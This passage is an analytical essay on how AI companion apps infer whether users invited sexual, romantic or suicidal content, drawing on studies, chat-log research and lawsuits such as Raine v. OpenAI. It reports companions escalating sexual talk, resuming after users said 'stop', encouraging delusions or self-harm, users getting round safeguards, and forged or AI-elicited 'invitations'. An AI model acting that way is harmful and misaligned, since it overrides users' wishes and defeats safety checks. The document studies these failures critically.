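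## The case for treating the opening as evidence of what the user wants

No companion app can predict almost perfectly what its users want, so an AI has to infer it from what people write. On the intermediate position, who raised a topic affects how likely it is that the user wants the content, but doesn't settle whether the AI may continue.

Like the case for letting the user's opening count, this position covers only content that is objectionable mainly because the user doesn't want it.

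### How much a hint is worth

In an invented example, a companion app has 1,000 adult users, of whom 100 want sexual talk. Half of those 100 ask for it explicitly, and so do 1 per cent of the other users, perhaps to test the app. Among those who want sexual talk, 40 per cent make an ambiguous joke, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. If the AI offers sexual talk, 90 per cent of those who want it say yes, and so do 30 per cent of those who don't.

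| What the user does | Users who want sexual talk | Users who don't | Chance that this user wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks explicitly | 50 | 9 | 50 in 59, about 85% |
| Makes an ambiguous joke | 40 | 180 | 40 in 220, about 18% |
| Accepts the AI's own offer | 90 | 270 | 90 in 360, or 25% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Nearly everyone who wants sexual talk accepts the offer, but so do many people who don't, out of politeness or curiosity, and people who don't want it are nine times as numerous to begin with. A "yes" is therefore much weaker evidence than an explicit request, which hardly anyone makes without meaning it.

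Whether 85 per cent is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose an unwelcome sexual reply does four times as much harm as a welcome one does good. If *p* is the chance that the user wants it, the AI should proceed only if

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4

which means that *p* must be above 80 per cent. The explicit request passes, while the joke and the accepted offer fall far short. For a mild swear word, where a mistake may cost no more than a success gains, anything over 50 per cent would do. If a mistake costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90 per cent, and even the explicit request isn't enough.

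The 80 per cent threshold is probably too low for sexual content, because the calculation assumes that a user who wants the reply won't get it at all if the AI holds back. Usually they can just ask for it.

In the eight-message chat, the recently single user joked about dating a phone and then answered "sure, ha" when the AI offered to flirt. Among users who want sexual talk, the joke is twice as common and the "yes" three times as common. If the two hints are independent, they multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by six, giving 6 to 9, or a 40 per cent probability, which is only half of what the suggestive scene needed.

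Even 40 per cent is a high estimate, because a playful person may well make the joke and accept the offer without wanting anything sexual. The second hint should therefore count for less than it does in the sum. The AI had also offered only flirting. A mistake is likely to hurt more a week after a breakup, which raises the threshold. The AI could defensibly have answered "sure, ha" with a light flirtatious line, but not with a night together.

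### Scope

A user's opening is much stronger evidence that they want content as explicit as the opening than that they want something more explicit. Suppose the AI is 85 per cent sure that a user wants a romantic scene, and 60 per cent of people who want one would also like it to become explicit. There is then a 51 per cent chance that this user wants the explicit version. Each further step can only lower that figure unless the user gives new evidence.

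*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had dated an AI while aged roughly 18 to 25, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman complained that her companion turned every topic into something sexual. When she objected, it told her that their relationship "had already reached that stage". The companion treated earlier intimacy as standing permission, although her objection was far better evidence of what she wanted.

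The AI also needs to check again as the conversation goes on. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions to simulated users, who pushed them towards 13 kinds of harm, including sexual content, manipulation and self-harm. On average, the models behaved unsafely in 9.8 per cent of one-turn conversations and 28.1 per cent of seven-turn ones. In about 84 per cent of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the model first failed after its opening reply, so a check made only at the opening would have missed most of these failures. Real users rarely push so deliberately, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary chats.

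### Withdrawal

Defenders of this position should make it a fixed rule that a "no" or a change of subject ends the user's invitation at once. If a user has asked for sexual talk every evening for a month, an AI that only weighed the evidence might conclude that tonight's "stop" was probably part of the game. Ignoring a sincere refusal is a much worse mistake than ending a scene too early, and the user can restart the scene in a few words.

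The AI must also not start again after a user tells it to stop. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion, "Stop. Don't do that. Shut up." It apologised and then began again.

Fiction makes refusals harder to recognise, because a character can say "no" while the user is enjoying the scene. An agreed safeword helps, because the AI won't mistake it for dialogue. A change of subject is more ambiguous than a refusal, but following the user to the new subject does almost no harm.

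### Decay

People's moods change faster than their tastes. A request for an erotic story on Tuesday is good evidence of what the user wants that evening, weaker evidence for Wednesday and little evidence for next month. Even so, someone who has asked before is more likely to ask again than a stranger is. If an old request leaves a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) that the user wants another story, a fresh joke like the one in the table raises it to 46 per cent. The same joke from a new user gives a chance of only 18 per cent. The AI shouldn't proceed in either case.

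An app should remember a user's "no" for longer than a "yes". One Replika reviewer quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues had told the app that they had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, but it tried to "speak dirty" on the second day. Exposing users again to something they have already rejected is worse than making them repeat a request, so an app with limited memory should keep the refusals.

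### When the AI should ask

If the evidence isn't enough to show what the user wants, the AI has to find out more or stay at the level the user has clearly accepted. It may not go further just because the user hasn't objected. The AI is responsible for resolving doubt, much as some reformers of harassment law would require the employer to prove that conduct was welcome.

The idea that software should weigh the cost of a question is an old one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's principles for systems that share the initiative with their users. *Value of Information* (2026) turns it into a formula:

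value of asking = expected result after the answer − expected result of deciding now − cost of the question

The AI should ask only if the total is positive. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) explains that not knowing what somebody wants is a serious problem only if a wrong guess would have bad consequences.

Under the formula, a question is useless if an AI companion would do the same thing whatever the answer. Suppose the user has made the ambiguous joke, and the AI tries to find out whether they want a sexual scene by offering to flirt. A "yes" raises the chance that they do from 18 to 40 per cent, which is still too low to start one, and a "no" lowers it. The AI should hold back either way, so the offer doesn't help it decide. An open question might help, because the user could respond with an explicit request.

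In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that, in rough outline, keeps several guesses about what the user means, reweights them after each message and asks a question only if asking looks more valuable than acting. In a test of household planning with simulated users, it achieved preference satisfaction rates of 56 to 59 per cent. A model trained to ask clarifying questions reached 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, the new assistant often went ahead without asking.

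OpenAI's general advice also favours acting. According to a passage quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the model "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear or difficult. This is sensible for a packing list, since the user can say what is missing. A user who receives an unwanted sexual scene can also correct the AI, but only after reading the scene.

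*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but seldom ask what the user meant. Anthropic's Claude models asked most often, but still in at most about 5 per cent of ambiguous cases without added context. The tests used factual questions, so models may be more careful about sex, but a developer can't assume that a model will ask whenever it is unsure.

### Settings, questions and matching

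A developer can resolve some of the doubt about what a user wants before the chat begins. A companion app could have adults choose the most explicit level they are willing to see, from a chaste romance upwards. The choice is private and deliberate, and the AI doesn't have to ask in the middle of a scene. The setting works best as an upper limit, since someone who allows explicit content hasn't asked for it in every conversation.

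The drawback is that people choose before they know what they will want. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and analysed 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of them donated. Only 11.8 per cent of those surveyed said they used the app mainly for companionship, but 68 per cent of the donated sessions included romantic or intimate roleplay. Among people who said they came mainly for entertainment, about 79 per cent of the donated conversations included romance. A setting based on a stated purpose would have been wrong for many of them.

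A setting also has to work, as the complaints about Replika's relationship settings show. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) proposes software outside the model that checks each draft reply against the user's chosen limits before sending it. This would be more dependable than relying on the model to remember them, but it wouldn't protect someone who chose a setting carelessly. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) argues that leaving such boundaries to users alone isn't enough.

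An AI can base a neutral question on what is happening in the chat, which it can't do with a setting. But "would you like this to become sexual?" is itself a sexual remark to someone who had not thought of it, and a "yes" would be an elicited request. In the eight-message chat, the AI could have asked whether the user wanted to talk about the quiet evenings or preferred a distraction. The user could then have made a sexual request without the AI suggesting it, although people often answer vague questions vaguely.

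Questions may also make people less watchful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before an AI made its recommendation, and the rest got one straight away. Some recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would arrive a week too late.

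People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52 per cent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39 per cent. They were especially likely to miss a fault in a part of the plan that the AI had asked about. Choosing a lock is very different from flirting, but the result is a reason not to treat a user's silence after a question as agreement to everything that follows.

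The AI can match the user's level of intimacy without exceeding it, which avoids interrupting them with a question or a form. If the user writes a kiss, the AI writes a kiss and leaves the next step to them. The user can lower the level by writing something milder. Chen and Hiniker recommend something similar, noting that people normally build intimacy by watching for signs that the other person wants more or less and adjusting.

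Matching the user's level also has drawbacks. A shy user may wait for the AI to go further while the AI waits for them, and a user who wants to be surprised will find it dull. Matching also gives little guidance when the user writes only "go on". And the AI has to judge the level by what the user volunteers, because if it counts replies to its own suggestions, it may mistake its own choices for the user's.

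For sexual content, matching the user's level of explicitness seems the best default. Its mistakes are the least serious, because a user who gets too little can ask for more. A setting can limit how explicit the AI gets, and the AI can ask questions only when a user seems to want more explicit content but hasn't clearly asked for it.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Nobody has measured the figures in the table, and the result is sensitive to them. If 3 per cent of uninterested users make explicit requests, rather than 1 per cent, the chance that a request is sincere falls from 85 to 65 per cent, well below the threshold. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that an assistant may lack reliable estimates of what users want and how they would express it. Their assistant relies on a language model's judgement instead.

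A defender can answer that simpler rules also rely on guesses. An AI that flirts after every suggestive joke acts as if such jokes were nearly always sincere. Stating the guess at least lets people challenge it. The ranking is also more reliable than the percentages, since an explicit request is better evidence than a polite "yes" under almost any plausible figures. But the objection does rule out false precision, such as an absurd rule that treats 81 per cent as permission and 79 per cent as a prohibition.

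The figures also depend on how many of an app's users want sexual talk. If half do, the chance that a particular user wants it would be 67 per cent after the table's joke and 98 per cent after the explicit request. If only 2 per cent do, the chance after the explicit request would be about 51 per cent. The available studies don't show which case is typical. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual roleplay was the main subject of fewer than 8 per cent of relationship-related posts in Reddit communities about AI companions, but many people who enjoy it may not post about it, and some of those communities ban explicit material. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes a clear demand for intimate roleplay among Character.AI's users, some of whom complained of too little sexual content.

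It seems fair for the AI to consider which app the user chose, because that was the user's own decision. Using the user's sex or age group is much harder to defend. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research suggesting that Replika's main users are young men. Even if young men wanted sexual talk more often than others, an AI that needed less evidence from them would wrongly assume that some of them wanted it. Judges made a similar error when they used a woman's reputation to infer what she welcomed. It is safer for the AI to adjust its estimate of what a user wants only for things that user has said, done or chosen.

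### Can a model apply it consistently?

This position is hard for a model to apply because it must judge the level of the content, how strong and how recent each hint is, and how serious a mistake would be, then judge them all again at the next message. The rule "never raise sex first" is cruder, but a developer can state it in one line and test whether the model follows it.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that better instructions would be enough. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of standing instruction, including ones to refuse, to clarify or to answer only on good evidence. They then checked whether a model that refused more often had become better at telling the requests apart or more willing to refuse anything.

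The instructions mostly changed how readily the models refused. Clearer instructions made them refuse more without reliably improving their judgement. Models told to rely on evidence were even slightly worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones than models told to answer directly. The study concerned dangerous requests, not unwanted ones, and tested three of the most advanced models on only about 30 requests each. But the same could easily happen here. A model told to weigh the signs of what a user wants might flirt less with everyone, including the people who asked it to.

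A developer can check whether a model uses the evidence of what the user wants by giving it pairs of chats that differ only in that evidence. In one version of the breakup chat, the user writes "sure, ha", and in the other they ask plainly for a love scene. If the model holds back equally in both, it is being cautious without using the evidence.

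## What a transcript can show about who introduced a topic

A developer who writes two versions of the breakup chat already knows what the user wants in each. In a real chat, someone has to infer it from the messages. All three positions depend on how well they can do this, because even a content rule requires some idea of the user's state.

### What a log settles

In *Meritor*, the trial court never settled the dispute over whether Vinson and her supervisor had had sex. Disputes like that should be rare with a chat log, which preserves both sides' exact words in order. Nobody has to rely on memory to establish who made the first suggestive remark. If a user typed "stop", a reader can find the message and see what the AI wrote next.

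Logs often preserve timing too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied chats from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. ChatGPT export files included the time of each message and the model that replied, but the PDF copies that some participants sent had no times. Timing can change how a message reads, because a joke made ten seconds ago may be an invitation to discuss its subject, while one made several days ago probably isn't.

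### What a log leaves out

The words "sure, ha" in a transcript don't show whether the user was amused, embarrassed or too tired to object. A colleague at the next desk would at least hear the user's tone of voice. Judges have misread a polite "not now" even when they had more context than a transcript provides.

Some of the text that shaped the AI's reply may also be missing. ChatGPT's exports flag some messages, typically system, tool or context messages, as hidden from the user. Moore and colleagues left these out of their analysis but noted that they can influence the visible reply. In a companion app, the hidden text could be a developer's instruction to flirt or a stored note about the user's tastes. Someone reading only the visible messages would have to guess whether the idea came from the model, the developer or something the user wrote a month earlier.

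Even the order of messages can mislead when nobody has falsified the record. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, and a new branch begins whenever the user edits an earlier message or asks for a different reply. The researchers had to choose one branch of each tree. Suppose a user finds a love story dull and asks for a new version four times, until one turns sexual. On the chosen branch, the AI brings up sex unprompted. The user never mentioned sex but did prefer that reply to four others, which the branch doesn't show.

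Pasted text also makes it hard to tell who introduced a topic. One participant, who often engaged in sexual roleplay, asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote about a character who was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed", and the user pasted the message into several later conversations. The logs of those conversations show the user introducing the sensuous character, but the chatbot had written the words at the user's request.

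The longest conversation in the collection ran to 5,067 messages. In a chat that long, the software probably stopped sending the early messages to the model. If the user asked for a romance in message 40 and the AI writes a love letter in message 3,000, the model may no longer have the request. The full log is the right record for deciding who began the romance, but a reviewer would need the shorter text that the model received to decide whether it broke an initiator rule.

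### Two annotators, eight messages

Careful readers can disagree about who introduced a topic even when they have the complete log. In the companion-app chat, the answer depends on how they interpret five messages: the AI's compliment (message 4), the user's joke about a date with a phone (5), the AI's offer to flirt (6), the user's "sure, ha" (7) and the AI's suggestive scene (8).

Suppose two annotators have to say whether the user or the AI introduced romance between them. Annotator A reads the AI's compliment in message 4 as flirting and the user's joke in message 5 as gloom about being single, so A names the AI. Annotator B reads the compliment as ordinary kindness and the joke as a hint, since the AI is on the user's phone, so B names the user.

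| Definition | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| First mention | Message 4, AI | Message 5, user |
| First offer | Message 6, AI | Message 5, user |
| First escalation | Message 6, AI | Message 8, AI |

A and B blame the same party only for the escalation, and they place it in different messages. A sees it in message 6, in the move from sympathy to flirting. B thinks the user had already hinted at flirting, so B considers the scene in message 8 the first real escalation.

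An instruction to count only explicit words would lead both of them to choose message 6 as the first mention and the first offer. But it would also mean ignoring every hint, including hints from users who really are flirting. That seems acceptable for sexual content, because those users can still ask outright.

Researchers usually measure agreement message by message, which can hide the problem. Suppose both annotators mark each of the eight messages as romantic or not. A marks 4, 6, 7 and 8, while B marks 5, 6, 7 and 8, so they agree on six of the eight, or 75 per cent. Since each marks half the messages, they would agree on about 50 per cent by luck. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

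κ = (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers often describe 0.5 as moderate. But A and B disagree about who introduced the topic, because each one's answer depends entirely on the earliest message they marked.

### What coders found in real chats

Moore and colleagues studied logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Every log showed signs of delusional thinking. They drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses romantic interest toward the assistant", and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. They also coded a sample of 560 messages themselves, with three people reading each one.

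Overall, the human coders reached a kappa of 0.61 with one another, and the AI model reached 0.57 with the human majority. Agreement varied a great deal with what they were looking for:

| Code | Messages on which all three people agreed, out of 20 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot discourages self-harm | 19 | 0.93 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm | 18 | 0.86 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 14 | 0.60 |
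| User shows delusional thinking | 13 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot encourages or helps with self-harm | 15 | 0.48 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 11 | 0.40 |

These figures are rough, since there were only 20 messages per code. But they are discouraging for an initiator rule about romance, because the rule depends on identifying the user's own romantic interest, and the coders often disagreed about that. They found plain statements about suicide much easier to identify.

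The researchers also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline. The odds that it would claim or imply that it was sentient were 3.9 times the baseline. The baseline comes from all the conversations, including those about physics and inventions, so part of the increase arises because romantic messages cluster in romantic chats.

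Two of the researchers checked all 81 messages that the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. In 56.4 per cent of these cases, the chatbot soon discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help. In 9.9 per cent, it encouraged or helped with self-harm. The 9.9 per cent figure may be too high, because a majority of the human reviewers agreed with the model on only three of the ten sampled messages it had flagged for such encouragement.

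The chatbots sent 45,086 romantic messages and the users sent 24,678, but these totals don't show which side started. The researchers' summaries of individual cases are better evidence. In one case, a user who was writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love after it produced love letters. The chatbot introduced the romance in that case, unless the user had asked for the letters as part of the script.

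Software that searched for the first romantic message would also often flag one too early. On randomly chosen messages, the model wrongly applied a code to about 12 per cent of those for which the human majority had rejected it. If that rate held throughout a chat in which the topic first appears in message 21, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 20 messages would be about 92 per cent (1 − 0.88²⁰). The true figure could be much lower, because some codes are more accurate than that and errors may cluster, but a person would still have to check the results.

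### Starting a delusion and keeping it going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure how much each side drives the other. They also used logs from 19 users, largely from the same collection, so the two studies are not independent evidence. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The chatbots did so in 28.6 per cent of their messages and the users in 15.3 per cent.

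In their statistical model, a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot can make later ones from both more likely, and this effect fades turn by turn. The researchers compared this with a simpler model in which chatbots had no effect on users. The full model fitted far better (*p* < 0.001), so the chatbot's earlier delusional messages help to predict the user's next one, even after allowing for what the user had already written.

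Users had a much stronger immediate effect on chatbots than chatbots had on users, with coefficients of 5.68 and 1.25. But the user's effect halved in about half a turn, and after roughly two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest on average and took about two and a half turns to halve. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going once a person has started it.

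That comparison suggests that users introduce the delusional content, but the model cannot test this. The first delusional message has no earlier one to influence it, so the model attributes it to the writer's usual rate of sending such messages, whether that was the user or the chatbot. The method also cannot rule out a common cause, such as a stored memory that shaped both sides' messages. The participants' experiences were unusually severe, so the pattern may not hold for other users.

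If the flywheel account is right, an initiator rule has a problem in long chats, because by message 500 the chatbot's last few messages may matter far more than who raised the subject on the first day. Chu and colleagues have still come closest to counting who raised the subject first, but their screenshots are cropped and can't settle the question.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

How people read chat logs now matters in lawsuits over suicides. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and assisted him.

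According to figures from the complaint quoted by Tech Policy Press, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence. Fortune (2025) reports the parents' account that Adam first asked ChatGPT for help with homework and other everyday tasks, and told it about his suicidal thoughts that December.

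OpenAI replied in court in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he used it. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) had already reported that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested a help line and that Adam found a way around its safeguards.

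The parents amended their complaint in October 2025. Their summary, *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), says the new evidence changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a trial judge took charge. In October, Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that lawyers expected four new suits to join the group. The order concerned procedure and decided nothing about what ChatGPT had done, so the family's counts and OpenAI's account of the chats are still unproven claims.

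### Frequency, order and encouragement

The striking gap between ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide and Adam's 213 proves little. ChatGPT tends to write longer messages than its users do, so it would probably mention almost any shared topic more often. Its count may also include messages that urged Adam to get help. If, hypothetically, 100 such messages each used the word "suicide" three times, they would account for 300 of the 1,275 mentions. Most of the mentions would remain, but the total alone doesn't show which were encouragement, which were warnings and which repeated Adam's own words. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals also proves little, since harmful replies could have come between them.

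If OpenAI's own system detected the developing danger when it flagged the messages, the company has less excuse for failing to act, whoever raised the subject.

Order matters more to OpenAI's defence. If Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, the company can argue that something else caused his death. But that argument depends on the order of events in his life, and the log contains only what he told the chatbot about them. Even if the log showed that he mentioned suicide first, that would not excuse a harmful reply.

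The family can concede that Adam raised the topic. Their argument about the order of events concerns how the relationship changed. They allege that the chatbot started by helping with homework and then "ingratiated itself into Adam's life" (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025).

The family's case relies mostly on ChatGPT's alleged encouragement. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, and they can argue both without showing that ChatGPT brought up suicide first. In the memorandum supporting the request that San Francisco Superior Court granted, plaintiffs in the related cases accuse OpenAI of "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Proof that the user brought up suicide first would fit that accusation quite well, because a product that mirrors its users follows their lead.

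Other suits rely more on the order of events. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple who allege that Google's Gemini led their "once-healthy" 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession". Evidence that she was suicidal before she used Gemini would damage their account more than similar evidence would damage the Raines', because the Raines can concede that history and still object to the chatbot's replies.

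Two lawsuits over the same killing make claims that call for different checks of the chat log. A former tech worker named Soelberg murdered his mother and killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one suit alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that she was spying on him, and the other alleges that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A reader could test the first claim by checking whether the chatbot agreed with him, but for the second would also want to know who first raised the idea of a divine purpose.

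The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 have the least need to show who introduced the topic. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, including to parents. If ChatGPT was unsafe for a teenager who discussed suicide with it, a parent who relied on those claims was misled, even if the teenager raised the subject.

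## Manufactured invitations, by users and by the AI

Even a complete and accurate log can mislead readers about who introduced a topic if one side manipulated the conversation. A user may make it look as if the AI was invited to discuss the topic, or as if it raised the topic on its own. The AI, or the company behind it, may lead a user into asking about a topic so that the user appears to have introduced it.

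Even if anyone can fake an invitation, whether invitations should count for anything depends on whom the rule protects.

### Whom a fakeable condition protects

Suppose an AI makes sexual remarks only to adults who have invited them, and the rule's only purpose is to spare people remarks they don't want. Little is lost if an adult gets round this rule by faking an invitation. Doing so misleads the AI about how the subject came up, but it also takes some trouble, and hardly anyone would take that trouble to get remarks they would hate to read.

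This person would rarely need to fake anything, because a plain request would work. People contrive invitations mainly when asking openly would fail, usually because the rule protects someone else or prevents some other harm.

Dangerous information is the clearest example. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI about a poison, one of them means to use it, and the AI answers only those who give an innocent account of how the subject came up. Half of the harmless people think to give one. The poisoner does too, because it takes only one sentence. The AI then answers the poisoner and about 500 harmless people, and turns away about 500 others. The proportion of dangerous people is one in 1,000 among those who ask, but about one in 500 among those who get an answer.

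An invitation is good evidence that someone wants the content, even if it can be faked, because people who fake one want the content too. But an innocent explanation isn't evidence that someone is harmless if dangerous people give one at least as often as everyone else.

A condition that takes no effort to fake can still stop people who don't try to fake it, such as someone who announces a violent plan in anger. It doesn't stop anyone determined, and it stops fewer people as users tell one another what worked.

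OpenAI applies this reasoning to political persuasion. Its October 2025 Model Spec forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. Although he has invited the persuasion, OpenAI wants the model to offer general arguments and not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could get round the policy by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". This makes the answer less useful to a user who really is that father.

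OpenAI is more permissive with questions about shoplifting. If a user says they run a small shop and asks which methods to look out for, the model should list common ones but refuse to give tips for getting away with theft. A thief could claim to own a shop, and OpenAI concedes that people may misuse such advice, but it considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused. The claim to own a shop is no safeguard, but the model limits the harm by leaving out detailed instructions, whoever asks.

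A company can test any such condition by assuming that everyone who wants the content will say whatever the condition requires. If the company would still accept the AI's answers, it can keep the condition. Otherwise it has to restrict the content itself or require something harder to fake.

A child can easily type a false age, so even an imperfect age check outside the chat protects children better than anything said in it. A user can just as easily claim that a colleague enjoys being mocked, and the colleague isn't there to contradict it.

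### Harder cases

A faked invitation is harmless only if wanting the content removes the objection to it, as it does with a dirty joke. An adult in despair may invent an innocent reason for asking about suicide methods. Although nobody else is at risk, this deception is harmful if it works, because wanting a suicide method makes the answer more dangerous.

Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, reportedly found a way around ChatGPT's safeguards. Someone who gets past a safeguard can be the person who needed it. OpenAI therefore allows no request to lift its ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the AI notices that somebody has disguised a question about suicide, it should treat the disguise as a possible sign of danger and offer support.

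On a shared account, an invitation shows what the person typing wants, but someone else may read the next reply. Suppose a mother asks for a steamy story on the family tablet, and her son opens the app the next day. If the app has stored her request as a preference, the AI may greet him with something flirtatious, even though he didn't ask for it.

The 2025 Spec allows for an unseen listener in a milder case, when a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The model should avoid a flat no, since a parent may be listening with a child. According to KIberblick, the October 2026 version has the model weigh the usefulness of remembered context against the risk that it is out of date, open to misreading or wrong for the audience. For sexual content on a shared device, an app should probably let the invitation expire at the end of each session, and the mother can renew it in a sentence.

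Some users may contrive a conversation to get an embarrassing screenshot. The output doesn't offend them, since they want it as evidence against the company. OpenAI has reason to prevent this, because one of the Spec's stated aims is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. But having the model treat every bawdy request as suspect would be a poor solution, because it would burden many honest users to frustrate a few others. The company can check a misleading screenshot against the full log.

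How much the screenshot proves depends on the accusation. If it shows the AI giving instructions for a weapon, it hardly matters how hard the user worked to get them, because the AI should have refused everyone. A safety tester who contrives such a conversation has found a real fault. But if the accusation is that the AI makes sexual remarks unprompted, a contrived conversation is almost worthless as evidence. The critic would need examples from people who weren't trying to produce them.

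### Why the AI's own messages carry no authority

Some manufactured invitations rely on what the AI appears to have said already. OpenAI guards against these by giving assistant messages no authority, so an earlier offer, promise or lapse by the AI doesn't authorise what it writes next. The 2025 Spec adds that the model should not let lower-ranking content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. If the AI has already broken a rule, it should stop rather than treat the breach as a precedent.

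The safeguard matters because developers can insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. A model might therefore receive a history in which it has apparently been flirting and has promised to go further. If assistant messages had authority, whoever forged that history could use the AI's supposed words to give it permission. Under OpenAI's rule, assistant messages have no authority, so the AI doesn't have to work out whether it wrote them.

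The forged messages can still affect the reply, since the model reads them as context and may continue in the same tone. Developers can also insert user messages, which do have authority, and a forged "yes, please" may look just like a real one.

Forging a user's invitation gives the developer no extra power over the rules, because a developer's instructions already outrank a user's. But it can make the model believe that the real user has welcomed something they have never seen. Better instructions to the model won't solve this if the forged record is all it has. Someone who can inspect the app, such as the company that supplies the model, an outside auditor or a court, has to catch the forgery.

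### When the AI's idea becomes the user's request

The ranking of messages also leaves a loophole for the AI. Because the user's answer carries authority, an AI that isn't allowed to volunteer something could hint at it until the user asks. A company may profit from this, as when romantic openings reportedly led Replika's users to a paywall. A model could also pick up the habit in training without anyone planning it.

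A request that the AI elicits from a user is more worrying than an invitation faked by an adult who wants a dirty joke. The adult gets the joke through their own deception, but the user gets content that the AI or its maker arranged for them to request.

In one example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user on the free version of ChatGPT is curious about upgrading but short of money. Although the user raised the subject, OpenAI treats "You should definitely upgrade!" as a violation and wants the model to say that the free plan may be enough.

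OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That wouldn't help someone using another company's companion app built on the same model. The Spec encourages outside developers to follow OpenAI's commitments for its own products, but doesn't require them to.

The October 2026 Spec addresses the problem more directly. Mowshowitz notes that it instructs the model not to get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Coaxing a user into requesting what the AI is not allowed to offer would arguably be indirect action, although the instruction may be aimed mainly at AI agents. He also quotes a passage that warns against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An AI that starts hinting because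 it expects the user to agree comes close to making that mistake.

### Entrapment

US criminal law has a defence, called entrapment, for people whom the government talked into a crime. Undercover officers may deceive suspects and offer them a chance to break the law, but they may not plant the idea in an innocent person's mind and persuade them to act on it so that the government can prosecute them. The defence applies only if the government *induced* the crime and the defendant was not *predisposed* to commit it.

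The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines containing photographs of nude boys. This was legal at the time, and he testified that he had expected pictures of adults. Within three months, Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit images of children through the mail. Postal inspectors then found Jacobson's name on the mailing list of the bookshop that had sold him the magazines.

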